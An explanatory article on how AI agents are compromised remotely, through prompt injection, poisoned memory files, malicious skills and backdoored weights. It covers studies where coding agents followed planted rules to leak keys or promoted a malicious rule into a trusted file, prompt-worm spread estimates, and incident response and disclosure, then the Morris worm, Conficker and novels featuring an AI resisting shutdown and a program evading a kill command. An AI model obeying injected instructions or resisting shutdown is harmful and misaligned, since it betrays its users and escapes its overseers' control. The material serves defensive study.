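# Remote compromise of AI systems by malicious code, and how it would be contained

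## What it means to compromise an AI system from a distance

Remote compromise of an AI system means that an outsider gains influence over what the system does without having physical access to it. The outsider may send code, as attackers have done to ordinary computers since the 1980s, or just text. Text works because the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT take instructions in plain language, through the same channel as the emails, web pages and documents they process. As a result, a model can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction and follow it.

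Some remote attacks on AI systems have happened. Researchers have demonstrated others only in laboratories, and a few exist only in fiction or in theory. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of which parts of an AI system can be attacked.

### The parts of an office assistant

A firm might use an AI assistant to handle its email, calendar and invoices. The assistant's core is its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored on disk as very large files. Serving software loads the weights and computes the model's output. The harness is the software around both that gathers text for the model, runs the tool calls the model proposes and holds its permissions. The harness also keeps a memory between sessions, often just a few text files of notes and standing rules. Tools let the assistant search a mailbox, send a message or run a command, and credentials (passwords,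 keys, access tokens) give those tools access to the firm's other systems. A model that can act through a harness in this way is called an agent, and all these parts together make up the AI system.

How much damage a hijacked assistant can do depends mostly on its harness, the software that connects the model to tools and data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how one malicious rule behaves in different settings. In a chat window, it may produce only suspicious text. In a read-only sandbox, a sealed environment where the agent can change nothing, it fails harmlessly. If the agent has access to a command line, cloud credentials and a messaging account, the same rule can destroy data. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send secrets to anyone, whatever its weights contain. It therefore makes sense to check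 what an assistant can access before checking whether its model has been compromised.

### Where hostile material lodges

The table below simplifies Matsuoka's inventory of the places where an attacker can leave something behind.

| Place | Usual way in | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | An email, web page, document or message from another agent | Until the session ends, unless the agent copies it elsewhere | Clearing the conversation and quarantining the message that carried it |
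| Memory | A note the agent saves, or a record it shares with other agents | Across sessions, for the life of the store | Rebuilding the memory from records of known origin |
| Configuration and plugins | A malicious plugin or an altered startup file | Across restarts | Reinstalling from trusted copies and replacing every credential within the plugin's reach |
| Weights | Poisoned training data or a doctored copy of the model | As long as the file is in use, sometimes through further training | Replacing the file with a known good version |
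| Other parts of the model package | A tampered template or loading script | As long as the package is in use | Reinstalling the whole package |
| Host software | A malicious installer or an ordinary break-in | As long as any other malware | Rebuilding the machine |

Each remedy fixes only the component it targets. Clearing a conversation leaves the memory unchanged, and a new model will follow a malicious plugin's instructions as readily as the old one did. Even deleting the plugin may not be enough. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of the add-on packages known as skills, describes how a skill can write its own rule into the file that the agent loads at startup. The rule remains after the skill is deleted, and the agent cannot distinguish it from one its user wrote.

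Malicious instructions are especially hard to remove from an agent's memory. In the experiments of *Zombie Agents* (2026), trimming, summarising and ranking the stored notes did not reliably remove them, and the agent could still appear useful in its normal work. A firm also cannot count on the agent to remove them itself. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted malicious rules in its memory files and gave harmless tasks to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. One rule would expose a private key, another would install a package with known flaws, and another would promote a brand of credit card. The researchers ran each attack twice, with an ordinary session in between. With Claude Opus 4.7, the attacks succeeded in 26.7% of the tests on average, but the rule was still in the files at the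 end of 96.7% of the runs.

Opus typically recognised the credit-card rule as an attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is arguably right when the files belong to someone else, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Given the package rule, GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it did not recognise the rule as malicious and moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace. The percentages are rough because each setting had only ten trials. The study also starts with the rule already in place. The researchers report that outside content rarely gets an agent to overwrite its own memory, but they base this on an initial exploration.

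### Malware, hijacking text, and malware with a model inside

Malware is the general word for malicious software. A virus attaches itself to a program or file and spreads when people run or share it. A worm copies itself from one system to the next, usually without anyone's help. Both words are decades older than language models, and headlines about an "AI virus" now use them for at least three different things.

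Ordinary malware can infect a machine that runs AI and steal keys or encrypt the disk without involving the model. A malicious "model" from a public download site often works this way, because some file formats can run code as the file loads, before the model produces any output.

In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with an older attack that enters commands into a database through a web form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the attack from its early, direct form, in which a chatbot's user typed the rogue instruction, to the indirect form that appeared in 2023. There, the user is the victim, and the instruction is in a web page or email that the application fetches, so one poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant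 opens it. Brodt and colleagues consider the database analogy too mild because the damage extends to anything the application may do. The attack works because language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. If the injected text also makes the agent pass the same text to other agents, it is a prompt worm.

Malware can also use a language model to carry out its attacks. One kind is a worm that spreads by breaking into machines, like other worms, but uses the model to work out how to get into each one. Researchers have run such a worm on an isolated laboratory network. Another kind finds an AI agent already on the victim's computer and tries to use it to search for secrets, as happened in an August 2025 attack on users of the software package Nx.

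Matsuoka points out that a prompt injection, a planted memory and a backdoor in the weights can all leave the same trace in the logs, such as an email nobody asked for. An investigator who looks only at that trace may mistake the cause and clean the wrong part of the system.

### One bad answer, or lasting control

Suppose an attacker emails the office assistant a fake invoice with a hidden line that makes it put the wrong account number in a summary. If the line has no other effect, the attacker has influenced one answer and must send another email to influence the next.

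The attack may continue, because the email stays in the mailbox and the assistant may fetch it again whenever someone asks about invoices. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because the instruction returns only when a question leads the assistant to retrieve it. If the assistant has saved the instruction to its long-term memory, the instruction enters every later session, whatever the subject. If the saved instruction directs the assistant to check a web page for new ones, the attacker can control the assistant remotely and change its instructions at will. A researcher demonstrated this against ChatGPT in October 2024.

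In the collection of attacks that Brodt and colleagues assembled, none of the three from 2023 outlasted a session, but five of the twelve from 2024 did. The collection mixes laboratory demonstrations with real incidents and favours prominent ones, so the rise is better evidence that lasting attacks had become possible than of how often they happen. Tests have begun to measure this persistence. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separately tracks whether an agent encounters an instruction, keeps it in memory, and later acts on it. A system that has stored a harmful instruction can still appear healthy for weeks.

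### The reproduction number

Whether an infection that spreads will grow or die out depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infected system causes before someone cleans it. Suppose an infected assistant sends five messages a day to other assistants, one message in ten takes hold, and the firm needs three days to find and clean the machine:

R = 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5

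One infected assistant leads to 1.5 others on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round brings about 58 new infections, for some 170 in all. Now let the firm block half the messages and clean within two days:

R = 2.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

Successive rounds of infection average a half, a quarter, an eighth of an assistant and so on, so the whole outbreak averages two assistants, including the original one. An outbreak can keep growing if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With these figures, faster cleaning alone would only lower R to 1, and blocking alone would lower it to 0.75.

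The figures are invented, but the breakdown is close to Matsuoka's, which multiplies the rate of contact by the time an infected agent stays active and by the chances that a message arrives, takes effect and persists. A defender can reduce each of these factors and doesn't need to bring any of them to zero.

Estimates for real software are scarcer and less reliable. *AgentWorm* (2026), a laboratory study of a prompt worm, estimated R at between 21 and 32 from its measured success rates, assuming that each agent had five contacts and that 5% of infections were cleaned in each cycle. If operators cleaned half of all infections per cycle, the study's formula would give an R of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, still enough for an outbreak. But the model treats all agents as equally connected, and they seldom are. In the runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected by the thirtieth time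 step passed the infection to nobody, while the top fifth caused 62% of the onward infections. Finding the few well-connected agents early would therefore probably limit the spread more than treating every agent alike. R also fell below 1 in these runs as fewer uninfected agents remained.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that any estimate of R applies only to a particular deployment, with its own permissions and contacts, and can't be derived from a benchmark of how often a model misbehaves in a single step. Even within one firm, a single average can mislead, because infection that passes back and forth between two kinds of agent may persist when R within each kind is below 1.

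### From detection to recovery

The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the standard American guidance on responding to break-ins, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It describes how organisations detect an incident, contain it, eradicate its causes and recover. Containment means preventing the incident from expanding, and it comes before anyone has removed the infection and often before anyone understands it.

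The firm might detect the compromise of its office assistant from a log showing the same odd paragraph in forty outgoing emails. It isolates the assistant by stopping automatic forwarding, cutting the outside connection and halting synchronisation with other agents. Then it revokes the assistant's credentials. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, after containment, whereas Matsuoka would have responders revoke an agent's credentials at the start. Matsuoka's order seems better for agents, because revocation works even when nobody yet knows whether the implant, the malicious rule left behind, is in the memory, a plugin or the weights.

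Responders sometimes prefer to let an intruder carry on inside a decoy environment and watch. Nelson and colleagues allow for this but warn that the delay gives the attacker time to compromise other systems. In the worm example above, before any blocking, a third day of watching raises R from 1 to 1.5.

Removing the infection requires going through every row of the table. The system must then be restored from copies made before the infection, which is difficult if the rule lay dormant for months. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to check the restored systems again before they return to service. Matsuoka would rebuild an agent's memory record by record from sources of known origin, because restoring a whole database may bring the rule back. A neighbouring agent that still holds a copy may also reintroduce it. The last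 step is therefore to check for reinfection and restore network and messaging rights gradually.

### Embargo or immediate warning

Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whom to tell. The law determines part of the answer, and the rest is a judgement about whether secrecy helps the defenders or the attackers.

The usual response to a newly found flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix it and the public learns of it after an agreed delay. During that delay, called the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, supports this approach on the grounds that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers if the people who run the software have no way to protect themselves. Yet under the scheme in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, those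 people are only sometimes included in the discussions, so they may be the last to hear of a flaw that puts them at risk.

An embargo also works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and AI has made that unlikely. In spring 2026 a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distributor had a patch, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

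Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter as a result. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a bug and users another 30 to install the fix. It now publishes after 90 days, fixed or not, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027 and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI, by contrast, left its timelines open-ended in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), reasoning that more numerous and more complex bugs might take longer to resolve.

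The vendors' objection is fair. A deadline does not guarantee a patch, and publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers who had not found it. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects overworked maintainers to "burn out and give up". Whether deadlines are justified depends largely on how often attackers rediscover a flaw during an embargo. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising, though no count includes attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet.

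The case for disclosure is stronger once an infection is spreading, because at least one attacker already has the method and silence mostly keeps potential victims uninformed. Anthropic's disclosure window for flaws under active attack is seven days. A warning can often help users of AI agents before any patch exists, for example by advising them to switch off automatic forwarding. Prompt worms pose a particular difficulty because the text that would help others recognise the attack is also the attack. A public warning can name the channel and the precaution, and the text can be shared privately with the people who run the filters.

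## The 1988 Internet worm and Conficker

In November 1988, a worm spread across the Internet in a single night. Responders were already arguing over whether to publish a working attack. They had no emergency plan, and most of them relied on the network under attack to reach each other. Twenty years later, responders were much better organised when the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers. They largely kept its author from using the infected machines, but could not get all the machines cleaned.

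The 1988 case is useful, even though neither worm involved AI, because several of the people who fought the worm recorded, hour by hour, what they knew and whom they told.

### How the 1988 worm spread

The worm began spreading on the evening of Wednesday 2 November. Its author, Robert T. Morris, was a graduate student at Cornell University, but he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. Logs also show it running at Cornell at about 5 p.m. Eastern time, which may have been a last test. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. The worm could run on two common types that used Berkeley's version of the UNIX operating system.

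The worm could enter a machine in several ways, none of which required anyone to open or run anything. It exploited a debugging feature in the mail program that let a stranger send commands in place of an address, and a flaw in "finger", a small service that gave out information about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords and exploited lists of machines that users had chosen to trust without a password.

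At least one of these weaknesses was known before the worm. Mark Eichin, one of the analysts at MIT, wrote that several people had reported the mail feature to Berkeley during an earlier release, yet the next release still had it. Some sites had switched it off themselves. His draft appears in the *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of a meeting held six days after the outbreak by the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency.

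The worm did its damage by running too many copies of itself, and it destroyed no files. Each copy was supposed to check for others on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would eventually quit. But one copy in seven skipped this check, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the worm, suggests that Morris may have wanted to stop defenders from installing a fake worm that would keep the real ones out. Even when a copy did check and was due to quit, it first spent time guessing passwords, and on a busy machine the check could fail. Copies therefore accumulated as machines kept reinfecting each other.

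*A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) records the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. The machine typically had between 0.5 and 2 jobs waiting to run at that time of night. The worm got in at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time, and 77 minutes later the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the worms, but 21 minutes later an average of 27 jobs were waiting.

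The overload caused by Morris's mistake made the worm more disruptive, but it also exposed the worm and probably shortened the outbreak. Experts told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while it altered files.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the worm usually put the number of infected machines at about 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, explain where the number came from. On the Thursday night a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT managers, who said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet:

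60,000 × 0.10 = 6,000

Some of them explained the sum. Others simply reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) objects that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT, though its own summary still gives "up to 6,000". A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of the Internet also comes to fewer than 3,000. These lower figures are more believable but still rough, since a survey over a damaged network would miss people who were cut off. Nobody made an official count because no organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole.

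The same Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be of much use.

### Thursday at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue

At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after 10 p.m. on Wednesday (all times are Eastern). Before midnight they and their colleagues had identified two of the worm's routes and begun to close services. At about 2:30 a.m. Peter Yee of NASA, who was working with them, posted a warning to a mailing list for network specialists. Just before 6 a.m. Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first repair, which disabled the debugging feature in the mail program. He also suggested renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine. This worked even against routes that nobody had yet understood.

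At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais at first mistook the worm for a local program that had run out of control. His group killed the processes and went out for dinner. When they realised what it was, they shut down mail and cut the lab off from the rest of the campus. At 3:10 a.m. Chesnais announced that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way to explain it to everyone "without using email".

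Spafford discovered the infection at Purdue at 7:30 a.m. The machines were so slow that he could not read his mail, which included Bostic's fix. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. After reading Bostic's message, he forwarded it to two large groups of readers and to more than 30 administrators, most of whom were hearing of the worm for the first time.

The mail repair was not enough, and at 2:50 p.m. Spafford warned that repaired machines at Purdue were catching the worm again. He writes that people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than 12 hours without publicising it. But Eichin and Rochlis write that MIT's staff recognised the finger service as a route only at about 6 p.m., when they saw the worm coming from a machine they had thought immune. Both accounts may be right, since the staff could have seen that the repair had failed without knowing why.

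By Thursday evening, people at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and the University of Rochester had each worked out the flaw in finger. The chronologies by Spafford and by Eichin and Rochlis show that the groups did much of this separately because their messages kept getting lost.

| Message | Sent | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous warning from Harvard | Thursday, 3:34 a.m. | Reached MIT early on Saturday |
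| Explanation of the finger flaw by Edward Wang at Berkeley | Thursday, about 8 a.m. | The colleague he sent it to did not read it for more than 12 hours |
| Spafford's forwarded warning | Thursday, 8:18 a.m. | Reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. |
| Explanation of the finger flaw from Purdue | Thursday, about 6 p.m. | Never left Purdue, because of a mail error |
| Bostic's repair for the finger flaw | Thursday evening | Arrived damaged, and many sites had no copy until Friday |

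### Disconnecting, and the warning that came late

The anonymous warning came from Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned. It gave three steps for stopping the worm, and Sudduth added that he hoped the whole thing was a hoax. According to Seeley, it was the first message to describe the finger attack, even briefly. Berkeley posted a fix for the finger flaw at 10:18 p.m., nearly 19 hours later.

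Sudduth's message sat at a mail gateway whose operators had shut it down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message took 26 hours to reach MIT, but the routing record they print shows that it arrived at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after he sent it.

Prompt delivery might not have saved all of those 19 hours. The message came from a fake address and told administrators to change their system software, so they had reason to distrust it. Still, it would have pointed Bostic's group to the finger service, and they could have tested the claim about it within minutes.

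Many sites disconnected completely. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military network and the main research network from Thursday morning until Friday morning. GAO judged that disconnecting was effective in the short run but also impeded communication about repairs. Isolation lowers the reproduction number by cutting an infected machine's outside contacts to almost nothing, so it can slow an outbreak even when nobody understands the cause. But the machine remains vulnerable until someone delivers the repair another way, and its owners may be afraid to reconnect it. Some sites were still offline almost a month later.

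Sites that shut off only their mail were still exposed to the worm through the finger service and guessed passwords, but could no longer receive the messages explaining those routes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory responded more effectively. Its staff disconnected from the network, kept in touch with Berkeley by telephone, handed out a memo at the gates as employees arrived, and explained the repairs at a meeting of 300 people. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no UNIX expert on site, received conflicting advice and had trouble telling which repair to trust. Spafford writes that many administrators elsewhere learned of the worm from newspapers or television.

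MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and they produced much of the analysis that other sites relied on. Their experience suggests keeping a few closely monitored machines connected while isolating the rest, as many sites did. It does not show that other sites should have stayed online, since few had comparable experts.

Even the experts had trouble proving who they were. When the MIT group telephoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attackers. They offered a number he could check in a public directory, but he never called back. The two groups exchanged code anyway. At the meeting the following week, participants asked for a way to confirm who had issued a repair and whether it contained malicious code. They also proposed a bank of telephone lines playing recorded bulletins, so advice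 could get through if the network failed. A firm whose staff coordinate through the same messaging system as their AI agents would need a similar separate channel.

### The dispute over the decompiled worm

The worm arrived as machine code, which people can barely read, so teams at MIT and Berkeley decompiled it into readable source code. MIT's team finished at about 5 a.m. on Friday, and Berkeley's finished about four hours later. On Saturday an argument broke out on "phage", a mailing list Spafford had set up on Thursday night, over who else should have the decompiled code. The list eventually had more than 300 recipients.

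Like most of the other groups that had reconstructed the worm's source code, the MIT team decided to publish how the worm worked but withhold the code. Eichin and Rochlis argue that writing a new worm from a description takes real skill, whereas anyone with the source could add a destructive line or two and recompile it. Jerry Saltzer, also at MIT, argued that the code should eventually become public. The team was willing to consider releasing it once sites had had time to repair their machines.

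Seeley worried that publishing a description of the worm might provide a "cookbook for bad guys", a phrase he took from a published paper on UNIX security whose ideas Morris had used. He published it anyway because thousands of computers already held copies of the worm, so another account seemed unlikely to do similar damage. Spafford thought that restricting detailed information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to respond.

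MIT's compromise seems sound for a program like this one. It gave administrators what they needed and withheld the part that would have saved an attacker the most work, although any skilled attacker with a captured copy could have repeated the decompiling. Morris II, the prompt worm named after Morris's, would be much harder to handle this way because its readable text is already the working attack.

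On Tuesday 8 November the government held a meeting on the worm. The official count was more than 75 people, though Spafford and Seeley put it at about 50. They came from universities, military and intelligence agencies and the FBI, and Eichin and Rochlis noted that the companies that sold the vulnerable software were absent. Morris's father was chief scientist of the organization that hosted the meeting. The participants credited an "old boy network" of UNIX experts, rather than the government, with stopping the worm. They made 11 recommendations, including a coordination centre and a response team. They also wanted one government office to handle the press, because reporters had taken up so much time at almost every site. Eichin and Rochlis found the recommendations hard to object to but doubted that they would work.

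The next evening Rich Kulawiec of Purdue told the phage list that he was making a disassembler available, along with its output for the worm. A disassembler translates machine code into a list of the processor's instructions. The National Computer Security Center called several people at Purdue, including Spafford, to have the file removed. The matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file.

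Eichin and Rochlis thought the officials had misunderstood what the file was. Any infected site could easily produce the same disassembly, and it was far less useful to an attacker than the decompiled source. The request may have made matters worse. Rumours about the file, and about a partial decompilation that had spent days stuck in a mail queue, led reporters to believe that a second outbreak was under way. One telephoned MIT and learned that there had not been one.

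### The founding of CERT/CC

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. This team became CERT/CC, whose guidance on disclosure came up earlier. GAO dates its founding to mid-November 1988, but Spafford writes that DARPA acted only after another break-in on 29 November, when someone used a flaw in a file transfer program to enter a machine on the military network. Operators cut that network's link to the research network, and the Defense Communications Agency called the disconnection a "test". Two days of confusion and rumour followed.

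In October, Berkeley had sent out a repair for the flaw in the file transfer program, but other vendors had not, and intruders used the flaw to enter machines at several sites that November and December. GAO concluded that attackers can also learn where a hole is from a published repair, so administrators have to install it before intruders exploit the hole. Staff at Mitre, a research corporation, had repaired many computers but not the one the intruders found.

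The new centre had five staff and could call on more than 100 specialists. Its job was to coordinate emergency responses, share information about flaws and repairs, and encourage better security before emergencies occurred, but it could not compel anyone to act. GAO described it as serving all the Internet's research users. Spafford understood that it would cover only the two networks linked to the Defense Department, and he worried that other networks would start rival groups. GAO also wanted a separate body, drawn from the federal agencies that funded the networks, to set policy for the whole Internet.

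### Conficker: blocking the author's orders

Conficker appeared in late 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier, and later versions also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that, by some estimates, it infected 15 million computers at its peak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* describes how it also disabled Windows updates and antivirus software, which cut off the supply of repairs. Defenders in 1988 had also lost access to repairs, but through their own actions.

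Unlike Morris's worm, Conficker was built to receive instructions after its release. Each day, every copy used the date to calculate the same list of domain names (website addresses) and tried to contact them for new instructions. The worm's author could reach the infected machines by registering just one name on the list.

Researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could run the same calculation in advance, so they began registering the names before its author could. They pointed the names at their own servers, which also let them count the infected machines that connected. The first versions generated 250 names a day, or about 7,500 a month, which a small group could register with some help from the companies that sell domain names.

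Conficker's author responded with a version that appeared in March 2009 and generated 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than a hundred top-level domains such as those of individual countries. The defenders now had to persuade registries around the world to block names in bulk, and they worked through ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) covers a containment effort of nearly a year.

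Each infected machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so a single name that slipped through would have reached about

500 ÷ 50,000 = 1%

of them that day. With five million infected machines, that would still have been 50,000. The author could try again every day, while the defenders had to block nearly everything, every day.

The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other without using a domain. In April 2009 the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of the machines.

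Two dozen technology companies, along with universities and institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group to run the defence. The Department of Homeland Security later paid for a review of its work, the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), usually known as the "Lessons Learned" report. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group thought its biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the infected machines. That is broadly fair, but the updates of April 2009 mean the success was incomplete. The group said its biggest failure was that it could not clean the machines. It also never identified the author.

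Blocking the domains stopped the worm's author from sending new orders, but it could not remove the worm from infected computers. Nor did it lower the worm's reproduction number, since an infected computer could attack its neighbours without new orders. The defenders could not use the captured domains to send out a cure, because the worm accepted only updates that carried the author's digital signature. Altering millions of strangers' computers without permission would have raised legal problems in any case. Removal was therefore up to the owners, many of whom probably did not know that their computers were infected.

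The group worked on closed mailing lists, among people who trusted one another. This could keep their discussions secret but could not hide the defence, because the worm's author already had the list of domain names the worm produced and could look up which ones somebody else had registered. The jump to 50,000 names came within weeks of Microsoft's public announcement of the group in February 2009. The announcement may have prompted the jump, but the author could have learned much the same thing from the blocked names.

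The American government received information but shared little in return, according to Route Fifty (2011), which quotes one person describing the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The review that recorded this complaint was ready in June 2010, about seven months before its public release.

In January 2011, millions of machines were still infected with Conficker and the Conficker Working Group was still blocking domains, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). A later archive, Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, counted infected addresses in more than 12,000 networks every day. It treats each infected address as a warning that the network contains old, neglected machines that other attackers may be using too.

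## Infected machines in fiction, from When HARLIE Was One to Network Effect

Novelists wrote about computer viruses and worms years before Morris released his worm, and engineers took the word "worm" from one of the novels. Fictional infections aren't evidence that a real one would work, but each author had to decide how the infection gets into a machine, what removes it, and which characters know about it. An incident responder would accept some of their answers, but others work only because the plot needs them to.

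### A virus and a remedy from the same programmer

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is mainly about an artificial intelligence, HARLIE, that fights being switched off. In one conversation, a character reminds another of a program called VIRUS, which ran on a computer that could dial telephone numbers. The program dialled at random until another computer answered, then copied itself to that computer and erased itself from the first. The second computer then began dialling for a third.

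As long as the program erases itself, every infected machine infects exactly one other, so the reproduction number is 1 and the number of copies stays the same. In the story, a bad telephone connection apparently garbles one of the copies. If the garbling removed the instruction to erase, each machine would go on dialling after its first success, and the number of infections would grow. Ray Tomlinson deliberately made the same change to a real program, Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 to move between computers on the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner. Tomlinson's version copied itself instead of moving, and another program, Reaper, found and deleted the copies.

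Random dialling would have been very slow in 1972. If one number in 100,000 had reached a suitable computer, and each call had taken half a minute, a machine would have needed

100,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 35 days

for each new infection. These figures are invented, but few telephones then had a computer at the other end. Morris's worm moved faster partly because the machines it entered held lists of other machines to try.

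In *When HARLIE Was One*, the programmer who wrote VIRUS also sold a program to remove it, called VACCINE. Real virus writers later did something similar. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* describes a search through a ruined disk that turned up the name and telephone number of a Pakistani computer shop, with the words "CONTACT US FOR VACCINATION". In 1989 somebody mailed out several thousand floppy disks carrying a program that scrambled the names of a computer's files and then displayed a demand for $189 to repair them. A victim who pays has to run a second program from the person who wrote the first, with no independent way to check what it does. For much the same reason, the responders who met after the 1988 worm wanted a way to confirm who had issued a repair.

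Gerrold may not deserve all the credit he gets for this passage. In a message to a network operators' mailing list, the security researcher Steven Bellovin gave him priority over John Brunner because Brunner's novel about worms came out later, in 1975 (Bellovin (2003), in *Re: Bell Labs or Microsoft security?*). But May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled interviews in which Gerrold said that he and his publisher had cut the virus section from the 1972 edition. May thought they restored some of it in later printings, once Brunner's book had made the subject popular. May was working from memory, with his own copy packed away, so someone would need to check a first printing. Gregory Benford was earlier than both. *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, a posting to a list for word historians, quotes his May 1970 story "The Scarred Man", which also has a program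 called VIRUS.

### Brunner's unremovable worm

In Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, computer networks dominate early twenty-first-century America, and the government uses them to control its citizens. Nick Haflinger, who has run away from a secret government school, can program the network from a push-button telephone with a stolen access code. Brunner calls the self-spreading programs tapeworms because, like the parasite, they have a head and a string of segments. One of them, sent in revenge, is meant to cancel a church's utility services. Nick destroys it with another worm.

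A more important worm protects Hearing Aid, a telephone service whose callers can talk in complete confidence. If the authorities attack the service, the worm will scramble traffic across the network. Nick notices that somebody is making enormous backups, apparently to prepare for a major outage, and realises that the worm will soon no longer deter an attack. He replaces it with one that nobody can remove without dismantling the entire network.

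Brunner was right about backups. An attacker who threatens to destroy data has little leverage if the victim can restore it, so criminals who hold data to ransom try to delete the backups first.

The unremovable worm is more doubtful, though it has a sound idea behind it. Shoch and Hupp (1982), two researchers at Xerox who named their own experimental programs "worms" after Brunner's, open their paper with a passage from the novel in which a damaged worm repairs itself. It sends out a duplicate head to collect the missing segments and put them back. A worm like that can undo a partial cleaning, and so can any ordinary worm if the responders leave its way in open. Suppose they clean 990 of 1,000 infected machines, and the number still infected then doubles every hour:

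10 × 2⁶ = 640

Six hours later nearly two-thirds of the machines have the worm again. (In practice the growth would slow somewhat as uninfected machines became scarce.)

Responders can avoid this without dismantling the network by closing the hole on each machine as they clean it. The sites that recovered in 1988 did roughly that. Conficker lasted for years because millions of owners did nothing, so a worm can be practically impossible to remove even when the repair for any single machine is well known.

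Nick's last worm publishes the government's secrets, so anyone on the network can read about officials' bribes and concealed crimes. It also emails the details of each crime to the people hurt most by it. In response, the government sends an aircraft to drop a nuclear bomb on the town that runs Hearing Aid. Nick breaks into the military's computers and forges an order that turns the aircraft back. The bomb would not have stopped the worm, because copies were already running elsewhere.

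This way of informing the public is almost the opposite of coordinated disclosure, because nobody checks the material or decides what to leave out. No program of 1975 could have done it, since it would have had to work out what millions of records meant and whom each one concerned. A language model could now do much of that sorting, but it would make mistakes, and false accusations would spread as widely as true ones.

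### P-1 and the kill command

In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers becomes an AI. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes it in 1974 to break into IBM mainframes. It follows telecommunications links from one computer to the next, records which attacks failed, and passes on everything it has learned to each new copy. The university detects it and expels him. He rents time on commercial machines, improves the program's ability to hide, and gets it to spread. Then he sends out a "killer" program to shut it down. The original program stops responding to him, and he concludes that it is dead.

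Three years later it contacts him at work. It calls itself P-1, speaks fluent English and has taken over nearly every computer in the United States.

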